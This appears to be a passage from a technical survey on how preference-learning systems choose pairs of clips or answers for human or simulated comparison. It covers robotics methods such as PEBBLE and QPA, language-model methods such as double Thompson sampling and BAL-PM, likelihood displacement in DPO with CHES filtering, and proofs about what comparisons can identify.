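*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) went back to random selection. Ensemble uncertainty had not improved on it and had slowed the updates to the reward model. Most of these experiments also used a simulated teacher. Some added pairs that needed no teacher. The program matched each early clip with a random clip from an expert's demonstration and automatically labelled the demonstration as better. Each query to the annotator contains two clips, so it yielded two extra labelled pairs. The two clips in such a pair should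 differ a good deal, since one comes from an expert and the other from a beginner. But the label only reflects the assumption that the expert plays better, so it cannot correct the reward model where the expert is wrong.

### Sampling schemes in PEBBLE and B-Pref

At the start of training, an agent acts more or less at random, so its clips all show similar twitching and people find them hard to judge. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore has the agent explore before the first query. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent earns reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. The reward is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest visited state. The first queries then come from more varied behaviour. PEBBLE also stores the agent's past experience and rescores all of it whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old runs.

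PEBBLE includes some behaviours taught by the researchers themselves, using one-second clips. A one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 50 queries, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. A four-legged robot learned to wave a front leg from 200. The two backflip results come from different learning algorithms as well as different queries, so the reduction from 900 to 50 does not measure the effect of query selection.

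For that, PEBBLE compared three ways of picking pairs from the record:

- Uniform sampling takes pairs at random.
- Disagreement sampling takes the candidates on which three reward models differ most.
- Entropy sampling takes the candidates whose predicted answer is closest to 50–50.

With a simulated teacher and 1,400 queries, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling at teaching the four-legged robot to walk. They gave no benefit over uniform sampling on two simpler tasks, a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah". On the robot-arm tasks, the uncertainty-based schemes generally did better than uniform sampling, except that there was little difference in closing a drawer or opening a window.

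B-Pref added coverage sampling, which represents each candidate pair by the states of both segments joined into one list. It then picks a set of pairs so that no candidate lies far from its nearest pick. This makes the chosen pairs differ from one another, but it does nothing to make the two segments within a pair differ. Two identical segments from an unusual moment would lie far from the other candidates and could easily be picked.

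The comparison covered only the four-legged robot, with ten runs per scheme. Disagreement and entropy sampling again performed best, while coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. B-Pref also tried hybrids that shortlist uncertain pairs and then choose a varied set from them, but plain uncertainty sampling did better than those too.

Another result supports treating ties as useful answers. When the teacher declared ties between close segments, the uncertainty-based schemes received more ties than the others but trained better agents from the same number of queries (2,000). Lee and colleagues suggest that uncertain pairs carry more information even when the answer is a tie. Entropy sampling ranks pairs of identical clips highest, but this probably did little harm here because clips cut at random moments from a walking robot's movements are seldom identical.

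B-Pref also simulated teachers less reliable than the perfect one used in most earlier experiments. Besides the teachers that could skip a query or call a tie, it included one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time and one that chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. A short-sighted teacher gave each step 10% less weight than the next, so the first step of a 50-step clip counted about 0.6% as much as the last. The learning algorithms often did badly with the 10%-error teacher and the Bradley–Terry teacher. Training the reward model on softened labels, a common defence against wrong answers, barely helped.

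*LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning several objectives from simulated teachers, still gained only modestly from picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than it needed. With a fixed number of queries, the amount of behaviour in each one mattered much more than which segments it contained. Counting queries favours long clips, though, because each takes a person longer to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. A fair test would fix the time people spend judging rather than the number of queries.

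### Choosing from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent cannot make new runs, because trial and error with a real robot is slow or dangerous. Shin and colleagues therefore take both the queries and the training data from existing recordings. Their program draws random pairs of segments from these recordings, scores each pair by how much the reward models disagree or by information gain, and asks a person to compare the segments in the highest-scoring pair. After enough answers, it uses the learned reward to train a policy on the same recordings, without acting in the environment.

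In one demonstration, the dataset showed a small robot travelling between random points on a grid. A person wanted it to circle anticlockwise, which no trajectory in the dataset did. But in some segments the robot moved anticlockwise along part of a circle, and the person could prefer those to segments where it moved clockwise. The program learned a reward for circling from a small number of such comparisons, and the resulting policy circled. Short segments helped here because the training algorithm could join pieces of behaviour from unrelated trips.

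Shin and colleagues also checked whether the usual test datasets needed a reward model. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained agents as before. On datasets of expert behaviour, the agents often did as well as with the true rewards, because the algorithms were largely copying the recorded behaviour. Such tasks can't be used to compare ways of choosing queries, so they kept only tasks on which the uninformative rewards cut performance by more than 25%.

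They also compared two ways of representing uncertainty about the reward: an ensemble of separately trained networks, and dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network to get a range of predictions. They tried each with both disagreement and information gain, and report that disagreement among separate networks did best. In Zhou and Biyik's later experiments, information gain did better. The ranking of these rules probably depends on how good the uncertainty estimates are.

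### Questions about behaviour the agent has abandoned

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offered an explanation for the weak results of active selection. A system like PEBBLE keeps old trajectories, and its reward models may disagree most about behaviour the agent abandoned long ago. A person's answer about that behaviour then improves the reward model in a region that the current policy never visits. Hu and colleagues compare this to giving a robot that is learning to grasp blocks sound advice about not hurting people, which does not help it pick up a block.

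They first showed the problem in a simple navigation task, where an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. A simulated teacher answered eight queries on five-step segments. Both random and disagreement-based selection typically chose segments away from the places the current policy visited. When the program took segments from recent runs instead, the agent learned faster.

A short calculation supports the idea. Let ε be the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let γ be the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The error in the policy's estimated long-run value is then at most

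ε/(1 − γ) + α,

where α is the error that the learning algorithm adds when it estimates value from the learned reward. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε + α. Errors in places the policy never visits do not appear in it. The proof assumes that the mix of states the policy visits stays the same from one step to the next. It also concerns only the value of the current policy, so a reward model could satisfy the bound and still fail to recognise a better way of behaving.

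The remedy takes little code. The program keeps a separate store of the most recent trajectories, usually ten, and picks random pairs from it. It uses a single reward model. Hu and colleagues combined this with two other changes and named the combination QPA. They also drew half of the agent's training data from the recent store, and they cut each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label. The table gives average scores over five runs with a simulated teacher; the PEBBLE runs chose pairs by disagreement.

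| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | QPA | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (% success) | 3,000 | 80 | 84 | 100 |

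On two-legged walking, QPA did better with 60 answers than PEBBLE did with 150. The other gains are less certain, because the four-legged scores had a standard deviation of about 300 for both methods and the difference in door opening is small compared with PEBBLE's spread of 40 percentage points.

These figures cannot show how much the choice of pairs contributed, because the runs used all three changes together. Hu and colleagues also added recent-pair selection alone to PEBBLE on three tasks (two-legged walking, two-legged running and the cheetah) and found a considerable improvement on each. They tested the full method on the cheetah task with 100 human answers from two people, who could skip hard clips. QPA again learned more from the answers than PEBBLE did, but the test was small and also combined the three changes.

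Misalignment does not explain every failure of active selection. Hu and colleagues note that it does not arise when all the compared runs come from the current policy, as they did in the 2017 system. Choosing pairs by disagreement still hurt that system's performance on some tasks. A poor estimate of uncertainty, based on only three networks, seems a more likely cause.

An agent that asks only about its recent behaviour may never get feedback on anything better. Hu and colleagues tested this by drawing 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole record, and performance on their locomotion tasks fell. However, the whole record adds only earlier behaviour, from when the agent was mostly worse at the task. The result is a reason to avoid using queries on old mistakes, but it provides little evidence about good behaviour that the agent has never tried.

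### Pairing a new segment with an old one

Hu and colleagues suggest that a very small store of recent trajectories may also give pairs that are too alike to be informative. For the robot-arm tasks, they used 30 or 60 trajectories instead of ten.

As an example of the trade-off, suppose the delivery robot used both routes equally often early in training and now takes the high street 90% of the time. Two recent trips then follow the same route 82% of the time. A recent trip and an early one do so only 50% of the time, and the recent trip still shows what the robot does now.

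In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025), the program cuts each new trajectory from the agent into segments and matches them at random with segments from stored trajectories. It scores each pair from 0, when all the reward models score the same segment higher, to 1, when they split evenly. It keeps only pairs that score above a set threshold, and generates trajectories until it has enough of them. The 2017 method takes the best of the candidates it has drawn, even if all of them are poor. The threshold spares the person those poor comparisons, although a pair of nearly identical segments can still pass if the models split over it by tiny margins.

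Reusing an old segment saves one rollout per query. It can also save viewing time if the person has already judged that segment and remembers it well enough not to watch it again. Ten separate pairs require the person to watch 20 segments. If each query after the first keeps one segment from the query before, ten pairs require only 11, a reduction of 45%.

A program can also use such a chain to infer answers it never asked for. If the customer prefers trip A to trip B and trip B to trip C, the program can record that A beats C, but this label adds no new evidence. Suppose the three trips have 300, 200 and 100 metres of quiet streets, and the program starts by assuming that the customer is equally likely to like quiet streets (w = 1) or dislike them (w = −1). After the two real answers, it should be 88% sure that the customer likes them. Counting the inferred answer as a third would raise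 its confidence to 98%, and it might then stop asking about quiet streets too soon.

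## Choosing the second answer from a language model, from 2020 onward

A language model can write a second answer much more easily than a robot can make a second trip. The prompt corresponds to the starting state. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random according to the probabilities it calculates. Two long answers are almost never identical. If each involved 100 independent choices between two words, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, about two pairs of answers in a billion would match. But many of those choices affect only the wording, so the two answers may still be near-duplicates.

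### Where the second answer came from

The simplest method is to run the model twice at a set temperature, a number T that controls how often it departs from its most likely token. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A 90/10 choice becomes about 99/1 at T = 0.5 and 75/25 at T = 2. Near zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the two answers are identical. A high temperature gives more varied answers but also more bad ones. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) sample from the model's five most likely tokens when generating answers for comparison, to make them more varied, but take only the most likely token when testing the model.

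Researchers who collected human labels usually varied the model as well. For their 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues drew summaries from the current model, its starting version, several baselines and the people who wrote the posts. In 2022, Bai and colleagues collected Anthropic's helpfulness data by having crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two replies at each turn. They retrained their models about once a week, so later replies came from newer models. For Llama 2 (2023), Touvron and colleagues at Meta took the two answers from different versions of the model and varied the temperature to make the pairs more diverse.

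For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI asked people to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, and the person reads nine texts instead of the 72 in 36 separate comparisons. The ranking holds less information, though, because nine answers can be ordered in only 362,880 ways. It can therefore carry at most 18.5 bits, while 36 independent choices could carry 36. Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt together in training.

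Tie rates are harder to find than sampling methods. The Llama 2 labellers had to pick a winner but could mark it as only "negligibly better", and the share of pairs given that rating grew as the models improved. Agreement between labellers gives a rough idea of how many pairs are close. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) puts it at 60% to 75% for data of this kind, but an agreement rate alone cannot show how difficulty varies between pairs. If every pair were equally hard, labellers would pick the better answer 72% to 85% of the time. If every pair were either obvious or a coin toss, between half and four-fifths would be coin tosses.

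Developers of open models now often use no human labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a pool of language models answers each prompt and a judge model scores or ranks the answers. This method contributed to the open models Tulu 3 and Olmo 2. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, developers instead paired answers from a small and a large model in the same family and assumed that the large model's answer was better, so nobody had to judge the pair.

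Different models can still give identical answers. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which several models answer each prompt and GPT-4 picks the winner. One prompt asked for a choice between female and male, and the chosen and rejected answers were both "Female."

Exact duplicates like this are easy to remove. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) does so in its simplest baseline by redrawing the second answer until it differs from the first. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, this takes about nine draws on average, which uses computation but no human time. Redrawing also changes the mix of pairs that people see, which affects what can be proved about the learned reward. It does not remove near-duplicates, such as another UltraFeedback pair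 in which both answers said that Dan got a coke out of the cooler and one added that he was the protagonist.

### Double Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, an idea from 1933 for choosing under uncertainty, draws one guess at random from all those considered plausible, then acts as if it were true. Dwaracherla and colleagues used double Thompson sampling, which does this twice, because they wanted the second answer to have a real chance of being better than the first.

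For each prompt, the language model Gemini Nano writes 100 candidate answers. Ten small neural networks, trained on the same preference data but from different starting points, each score every candidate. The program picks one network at random and uses its highest-scoring candidate as the first answer. It then picks a network at random again and uses that network's highest-scoring candidate as the second. If both answers are the same candidate, it redraws the second network, up to 30 times. If they still match, it picks the second answer at random from the other candidates.

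The method falls back on a random answer more often when more of the networks agree. If five of the ten rate the same answer highest, 30 failed redraws in a row are practically impossible. If nine do, and that answer is chosen first, all 30 redraws fail about 4% of the time. If all ten do, the second answer is always random. The person then probably sees a predictable pair, although an unexpected answer could reveal a mistake that all ten networks share.

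Dwaracherla and colleagues compared this method with three others:

- Passive exploration draws two different answers from the language model.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours answers with high scores.
- Infomax picks the pair with the highest ensemble disagreement.

Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that it keeps collecting comparisons of answers that earlier feedback has shown to be poor. Regret-based queries address this weakness in robotics.

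Double Thompson sampling needed about 3,000 queries to match the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Neither method ever showed a duplicate, so the reduction came from choosing better among different answers. To measure performance, the researchers took the candidate that the learned reward model scored highest among 100 and recorded how often a judge preferred it to an ordinary answer from Gemini Nano. They did not train the language model in this test.

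A simulated rater supplied all the labels and the final judgements. It was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and fitted to Anthropic's human data, and it predicted about 75% of held-out human choices correctly. It drew each label at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and gave the same label twice to the same query only 62% of the time on average. This noise is realistic, but the simulation does not show how people would cope with near-duplicates. Such pairs can arise because two candidates that differ by a comma can each score highest under a different network, and the redraw rule accepts them.

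Asghari and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier system, have since trained the language model along with the reward model. Their program updates both after every 64 comparisons, tracks uncertainty about the reward, and uses that uncertainty to guide the choice of answers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model matched one trained in the standard way on 200,000. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the labels in place of human raters. The gain cannot be attributed to pair selection alone, because the method also uses frequent updates and a small change to the training rule that stops performance from collapsing. They also project that a million labels could match the results of a billion, but this extrapolates far beyond the 200,000 prompts they had for training.

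### Avoiding redundant prompts

People usually label pairs in large batches, because updating a language model after every label would be slow. If a program scores each pair separately and sends the top few hundred to labellers, many of those pairs may be nearly identical. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore lists diversity among the criteria for choosing queries.

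Melo and colleagues studied this with the human labels that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The pool had about 93,000 labelled pairs of summaries but only about 14,000 different posts, so each post appeared in six or seven pairs on average. They first tried selecting pairs by information gain, using an ensemble of small networks on top of a language model. On average, only about 70% of the posts in each batch were distinct, and the method did no better than random selection on the Reddit data.

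Their own method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts. It picks the pair with the highest value of

information gain + β·(log D − ψ(n + 1)/m).

D measures how isolated the prompt is from the others, using the language model's internal representation of the text, a list of m numbers. The count n is the number of similar prompts already chosen, and β sets the weight of the bonus. The function ψ rises by 1 when n goes from zero to one, then by ½, then by ⅓, so the first similar prompt reduces the bonus most. The program updates n after every pick, which is quick, and recalculates the information gain only after people have labelled the whole batch.

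The bonus depends only on the prompt. It discourages asking about the same post twice, but gives two identical summaries of an unusual post the same bonus as two very different ones. Only the information-gain term, which is zero for identical summaries, works against choosing them. If β is too large, the method can select an uninformative pair just because its prompt is unusual.

BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict human choices equally well on held-out Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles, which it had not trained on. The reduction on Reddit was about the same with language models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters. These reductions are smaller than the tenfold one for double Thompson sampling, but people supplied BAL-PM's labels. BAL-PM could also only pick from pairs that someone had already labelled, whereas double Thompson sampling chose two answers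 out of 100.

Part of BAL-PM's advantage may come from the repeated prompts in this dataset. A new collection could avoid them by using each prompt once, as Asghari and colleagues did. Melo and colleagues tested only how well the reward model predicted choices, and left its use in training a language model to future work. They warn that nonsensical prompts could receive a high bonus just for being unusual.

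### Training directly on the pairs

The methods described so far fit a reward model to the pairs and train the policy in a separate stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

It starts from the usual training goal, which is to earn a high reward without drifting too far from a reference model, normally the model before preference training. If π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability of giving answer y, the policy that best meets this goal is

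π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

where β sets the penalty for drifting and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

A policy therefore implies a reward. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If the labeller preferred A to B, DPO adjusts the policy to reduce

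−log σ(β·[log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))]).

When A and B are identical, the bracket is zero for any policy, so the policy still learns nothing from a duplicate. Near-duplicates have a different effect than they do with a separate reward model, and can harm training.

### How the preferred answer can become less likely

DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer, A, relative to that of B. Both probabilities can still fall, as long as B's falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answers' likelihood during training.

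To see why it happens, let a be the gradient of log π(A), a list of numbers showing how much a small change in each of the model's parameters would raise it. Let b be the same for B. One small training step moves the parameters in the direction a − b. To a first approximation, the effects are proportional to

- a·a − a·b for log π(A),
- a·b − b·b for log π(B),
- |a − b|² for the gap between them.

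The last quantity is never negative, so the gap grows. But the first, the change in log π(A), is negative whenever a·b is larger than a·a. This happens when the two answers depend on the parameters in similar ways and B's gradient is larger. With a = (1, 0) and b = (1.2, 0.5), log π(A) changes by −0.2 and log π(B) by −0.49. The gap grows by 0.29 even though both answers become less likely.

If every answer had its own adjustable score, this could not happen, because the first quantity would be 1 − π(A) + π(B), which is never negative. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so lowering B's probability can also lower A's. In a separate reward model, lowering both scores by the same amount changes nothing, because only the difference between scores matters. In DPO the scores are tied to probabilities, which must add up to one, so when A and B both lose probability,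 some other answer gains it.

That other answer can mean the opposite of A. Suppose a model represents each word by two numbers, for how affirmative and how emphatic it is, with "No" at (−1, 0), "Never" at (−1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (1, 0). Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along the difference between them, (0.5, −1). The state becomes less emphatic but also more affirmative, because "No" is less negative than "Never". A full step of (0.5, −1) lowers the score of "Never" by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. If the model started with probabilities of 85% for "No", 10% for "Yes" and 5% for "Never", it would end with about 75%, 24% and 1%.

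Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, chose the preferred and rejected words themselves, and trained on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
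| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |

The last row shows the largest fall, but it is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or spacing. In the other three rows, some of the probability also went to such variants, but the words in the table do not mean the same as the preferred one. In these examples, the damage occurred where the two words were already close in meaning.

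### Edit distance or hidden representations

If similar pairs cause displacement, a program could look for them before training, but it would need a measure of similarity. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) had suggested edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. In their view, pairs with a small edit distance relative to their length risk causing displacement.

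Edit distance is a poor measure of how much two answers differ in meaning. "Your parcel is at the door" and "Your parcel is not at the door" differ by one word. "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this is something I have to decline" share only the word "I", though both are refusals.

Razin and colleagues instead compare the model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers it computes from the text before predicting each token. Let S(A) be the sum of these lists over all the tokens of A, and S(B) the same for B. Their measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES, is

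CHES = S(A)·S(B) − S(A)·S(A).

This score has the same form as a·b − a·a, which is positive when A falls, but it uses hidden representations instead of gradients. To derive it, the researchers treated the representations as if training could adjust them directly, and set to one a group of coefficients that they found were mostly positive. Identical answers score zero, which is consistent with DPO learning nothing from them. Pairs can score above zero when the rejected answer is longer, because it then adds more terms to the first product.

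To test the two measures, the researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by each and took five sets of 512 pairs, from the least similar to the most similar. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each set and repeated this three times. With CHES, the order of the sets matched the amount of displacement perfectly in every model. Training on the low-scoring sets made the preferred answers more likely, and training on the high-scoring sets made them much less likely. Edit distance predicted almost nothing, because the preferred answers became more likely in nearly every set, whatever the set's rank. A simpler comparison of the two final hidden representations did no better. Results on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, were similar.

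This is strong evidence that CHES is the better way to screen an ordinary dataset, but it doesn't show that a small edit distance is always harmless. Pal and colleagues' analysis covered answers that differ in a single token, and few UltraFeedback pairs are likely to be that close, because different models wrote the answers. Some methods produce such pairs on purpose. Pivotal token search, for example, builds pairs that share a beginning and diverge at one decisive token.

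### What filtering did to refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried a task where displacement could be dangerous. They wanted two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request in the safety test SORRY-Bench. An automatic judge marked whether each answer was a refusal. Refusals were preferred to other answers, and a reward model chose between two answers of the same kind.

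The models were already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the requests both answers were refusals. On the one question that mattered, most of the pairs were ties. Training on them with DPO had the opposite of the intended effect:

| Model | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the requests used in training, and the drop on unseen requests was similar. Breaking ties at random led to much the same result, so the tie-breaking method did not cause the drop. Training only on pairs with no refusals also lowered the refusal rate, so pairs of refusals were not the only cause.

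When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Most of these pairs contained one refusal and one answer that complied. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Another common remedy, adding a term to the training loss that directly rewards the preferred answer, prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Training on a separate set of human-labelled answers from varied models caused no displacement.

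Filtering after labelling discards at least 85% of the labelling work. This hardly matters with an automatic judge, but it would be expensive with human labellers. CHES depends on which answer won, so a program cannot settle on a single score before labelling. It could, however, compute the score for each possible winner and redraw the second answer if either score is too high. Razin and colleagues did not test this, but checking before labelling would save the labellers' time.

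### Changing the loss or improving the answers

Yang and colleagues changed the training rule instead of the pairs. Their method, DPO-Shift, multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a number f slightly below 1, so training lowers that answer's probability less strongly. The change in log π(A) is then proportional to a·a − f·(a·b). In the earlier example with a = (1, 0) and b = (1.2, 0.5), setting f to 0.8 turns a fall of 0.2 into a rise of 0.04, but the gap between the answers grows by 0.19 instead of 0.29. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds in general when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is large enough. On UltraFeedback's test set, a·b was positive for 71.4% of pairs. This suggests that similar gradients are common, but the figure overstates how many preferred answers would fall, because a fall requires a·b to exceed a·a.

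DPO-Shift also changes the effect of a pair with identical answers. When f is below 1, the two rewards no longer cancel, so training makes the shared answer more likely. For the pair with "Female." twice, the model would learn to imitate an answer that the labeller never preferred to anything else.

The benefits of DPO-Shift were modest on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks graded by GPT-4o. A Llama 3 model scored 6.51 with DPO and 6.74 with the best fixed value of f, but only three of the ten fixed values beat DPO. None did for a Qwen 2 model, although gradually increasing f from 0.95 to 1 raised its score from 6.88 to 7.04. DPO-Shift was much better at predicting the preferred answers in the test data, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, where lower is better) of 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. But the method was designed to make those answers more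 likely, so this result is little evidence of the quality of the model's own answers.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied which answers enter the pairs. They proved that a training step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often than the current model predicts, and doesn't change the probability of an answer that never appears in the pairs. The proof ignores how updating one answer affects another. When they trained for one step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as the proof predicts. When they trained for one step on many pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely. They attributed this to similarities in meaning between answers across the dataset.

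This seems to contradict Razin and colleagues, who found large drops with only one pair, but the experiments differed. Razin and colleagues chose single words that the model represents in related ways and recorded the largest drop over a whole training run, while Kim and colleagues used full answers and looked at a single step. Both results fit the gradient calculation, in which A falls only if the push against similar text outweighs the push in favour of A. The similar text can be the rejected answer in the same pair or in another one.

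Kim and colleagues recommend using best-of-K sampling to improve the preferred answer in each pair. The language model generates K answers, a reward model selects the best, and that answer is paired with one ordinary answer. In a simplified mathematical model of training, these pairs give a stronger learning signal than ordinary pairs when the policy is far from its target. When the policy is close to its target, they carry at most three-quarters of the Fisher information of ordinary pairs, because the best of several good answers differs little from the others.

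They tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to choose the answers. When they replaced UltraFeedback's preferred answers with the model's own best ones, the resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons against a policy trained on the original pairs. After a second round, the new policy won 52.1% against the first-round policy and 58.6% against the one trained on the original pairs. The first two margins are small, and the third may be partly due to the additional training in the second round.

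Melikidze and colleagues choose pairs of answers that they expect to differ widely in quality. 30 open models answer each prompt, an ensemble estimates the quality of each answer, and a language model labels the chosen pair. They compared nine ways of choosing the pair, including two new ones. Double reversed Thompson sampling takes the best answer under one plausible set of scores and the worst under another. DeltaUCB takes the pair with the widest gap between the highest plausible score for the first answer and the lowest plausible score for the second, based on the ensemble's estimates. Averaged over four datasets, these two beat the other methods, including ordinary double Thompson sampling, for training both language models with DPO and reward models. They matched or beat methods that ignore uncertainty with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

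For DPO the result makes sense, since lowering the probability of the rejected answer is less likely to lower that of the chosen one when the two differ greatly in quality. It is more surprising for reward models, because a pair with a predictable winner should teach them little. The source of the answers may explain it. Dwaracherla and colleagues took all 100 candidates from one model and needed to find the best, so comparisons between good answers of similar quality were useful. A pool of 30 models of widely varying ability contains many bad answers, and a reward model has to learn to recognise those too.

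## What a set of pairs can and cannot reveal, proofs from 2021 onward

Each pair tests only the features in which its two trajectories differ, so even a thousand informative pairs can leave half the reward unknown. Researchers have proved how quickly a set of comparisons narrows down the reward and what stays unknown after any number of answers. Most of these proofs assume that people answer as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. When people answer differently, the choice of pairs also affects which reward the program learns.

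### Several features at once

With several features, the score is r = w·φ, where φ lists the trajectory's features and w lists their weights. The difference between two trajectories, Δφ, is then also a list, and the Fisher information from one pair becomes a matrix:

I(w) = p(1 − p)·ΔφΔφᵀ.

In a pair's matrix, the entry for features i and j is p(1 − p) times the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. With one feature, this is the earlier p(1 − p)·d². The matrix for a set of separate pairs is the sum of their matrices.

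Suppose the delivery robot's customer cares about speed and distance from obstacles, with a true weight of 1 on each. The table shows what can be learned from 100 answers for each of four ways of building the pairs. Every pair has a score difference of 2, so p is always 0.88.

| Differences in (speed, distance) | Speed entry | Distance entry | Cross entry | What the answers determine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
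| 100 pairs at (2, 0) | 42 | 0 | 0 | Speed weight to ±0.15, distance weight not at all |
| 100 pairs at (1, 1) | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 | Only the sum of the two weights |
| 50 at (2, 0), 50 at (0, 2) | 21 | 21 | 0 | Each weight to ±0.22 |
| 50 at (2, 0), 50 at (1, 1) | 26 | 5 | 5 | Speed to ±0.22, distance to ±0.49 |

In the first row, the distance entry would still be zero after a million answers. Each answer would have the same probability whether the customer's weight on distance was 1, 100 or −5, so the program will use its starting guess for that weight.

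In the second row, the faster trip is always the one that keeps further from obstacles, so weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit the answers equally well. This ambiguity is easier to miss because both features vary and both have positive entries.

In general, learning k weights takes at least k differences that are not combinations of one another. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain at most eight such differences, because every other difference is a sum of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking.

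### How fast the estimate improves

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a matching bound on the error. Let Σ be the average of ΔφΔφᵀ over n pairs, and let e be the fitted weights minus the true ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

√(eᵀ(Σ + λI)e) ≤ C·√((k + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

Here k is the number of features, B limits the size of the weights, C is a constant, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. Apart from λ, the left side is the typical error in the predicted score difference for the pairs in the dataset. Quadrupling the number of pairs roughly halves it. But if the two trajectories in every pair differ only in speed, an incorrect distance weight doesn't add to this error, so the bound can hold even when that weight is badly wrong.

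The remaining term, γ, is the value of p(1 − p) at a score difference of LB, where L limits the size of the features. It is 0.018 at LB = 4 and 0.0003 at LB = 8. The guarantee is therefore weak when scores can be far apart, for the same reason that lopsided pairs provide little information.

When people compare whole trajectories, Δφ is the difference between the two trajectories' features, summed over all steps. Any stretch that both trajectories share cancels out. Δφ is also zero for two trips through the same streets in a different order, so they form a duplicate pair for this learner even though the customer can see the difference.

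Comparisons also determine only relative scores. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, one option has features (1, 1) and the other (1, 0). Because the first feature is the same in both, comparing them reveals nothing about its weight. The uncertainty about either option's score therefore has no limit, but the uncertainty about the difference between the scores shrinks with more answers. This is enough for choosing between the two options, but not for judging a third that lacks the first feature.

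A policy that maximises the fitted score can exploit these gaps. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four options in which such a policy loses at least 0.1 points on average, however many comparisons the program collects. They propose judging each policy by its lowest expected score, relative to a reference such as the most common behaviour, under any weights that fit the data well. With speed-only pairs, a robot following this rule would keep its usual distance from obstacles, because any change could turn out very badly. In their tests of both approaches on the four-option problem, with 10 to 500 simulated answers, the fitted weights converged in the sense of the bound, but only the cautious policy improved.

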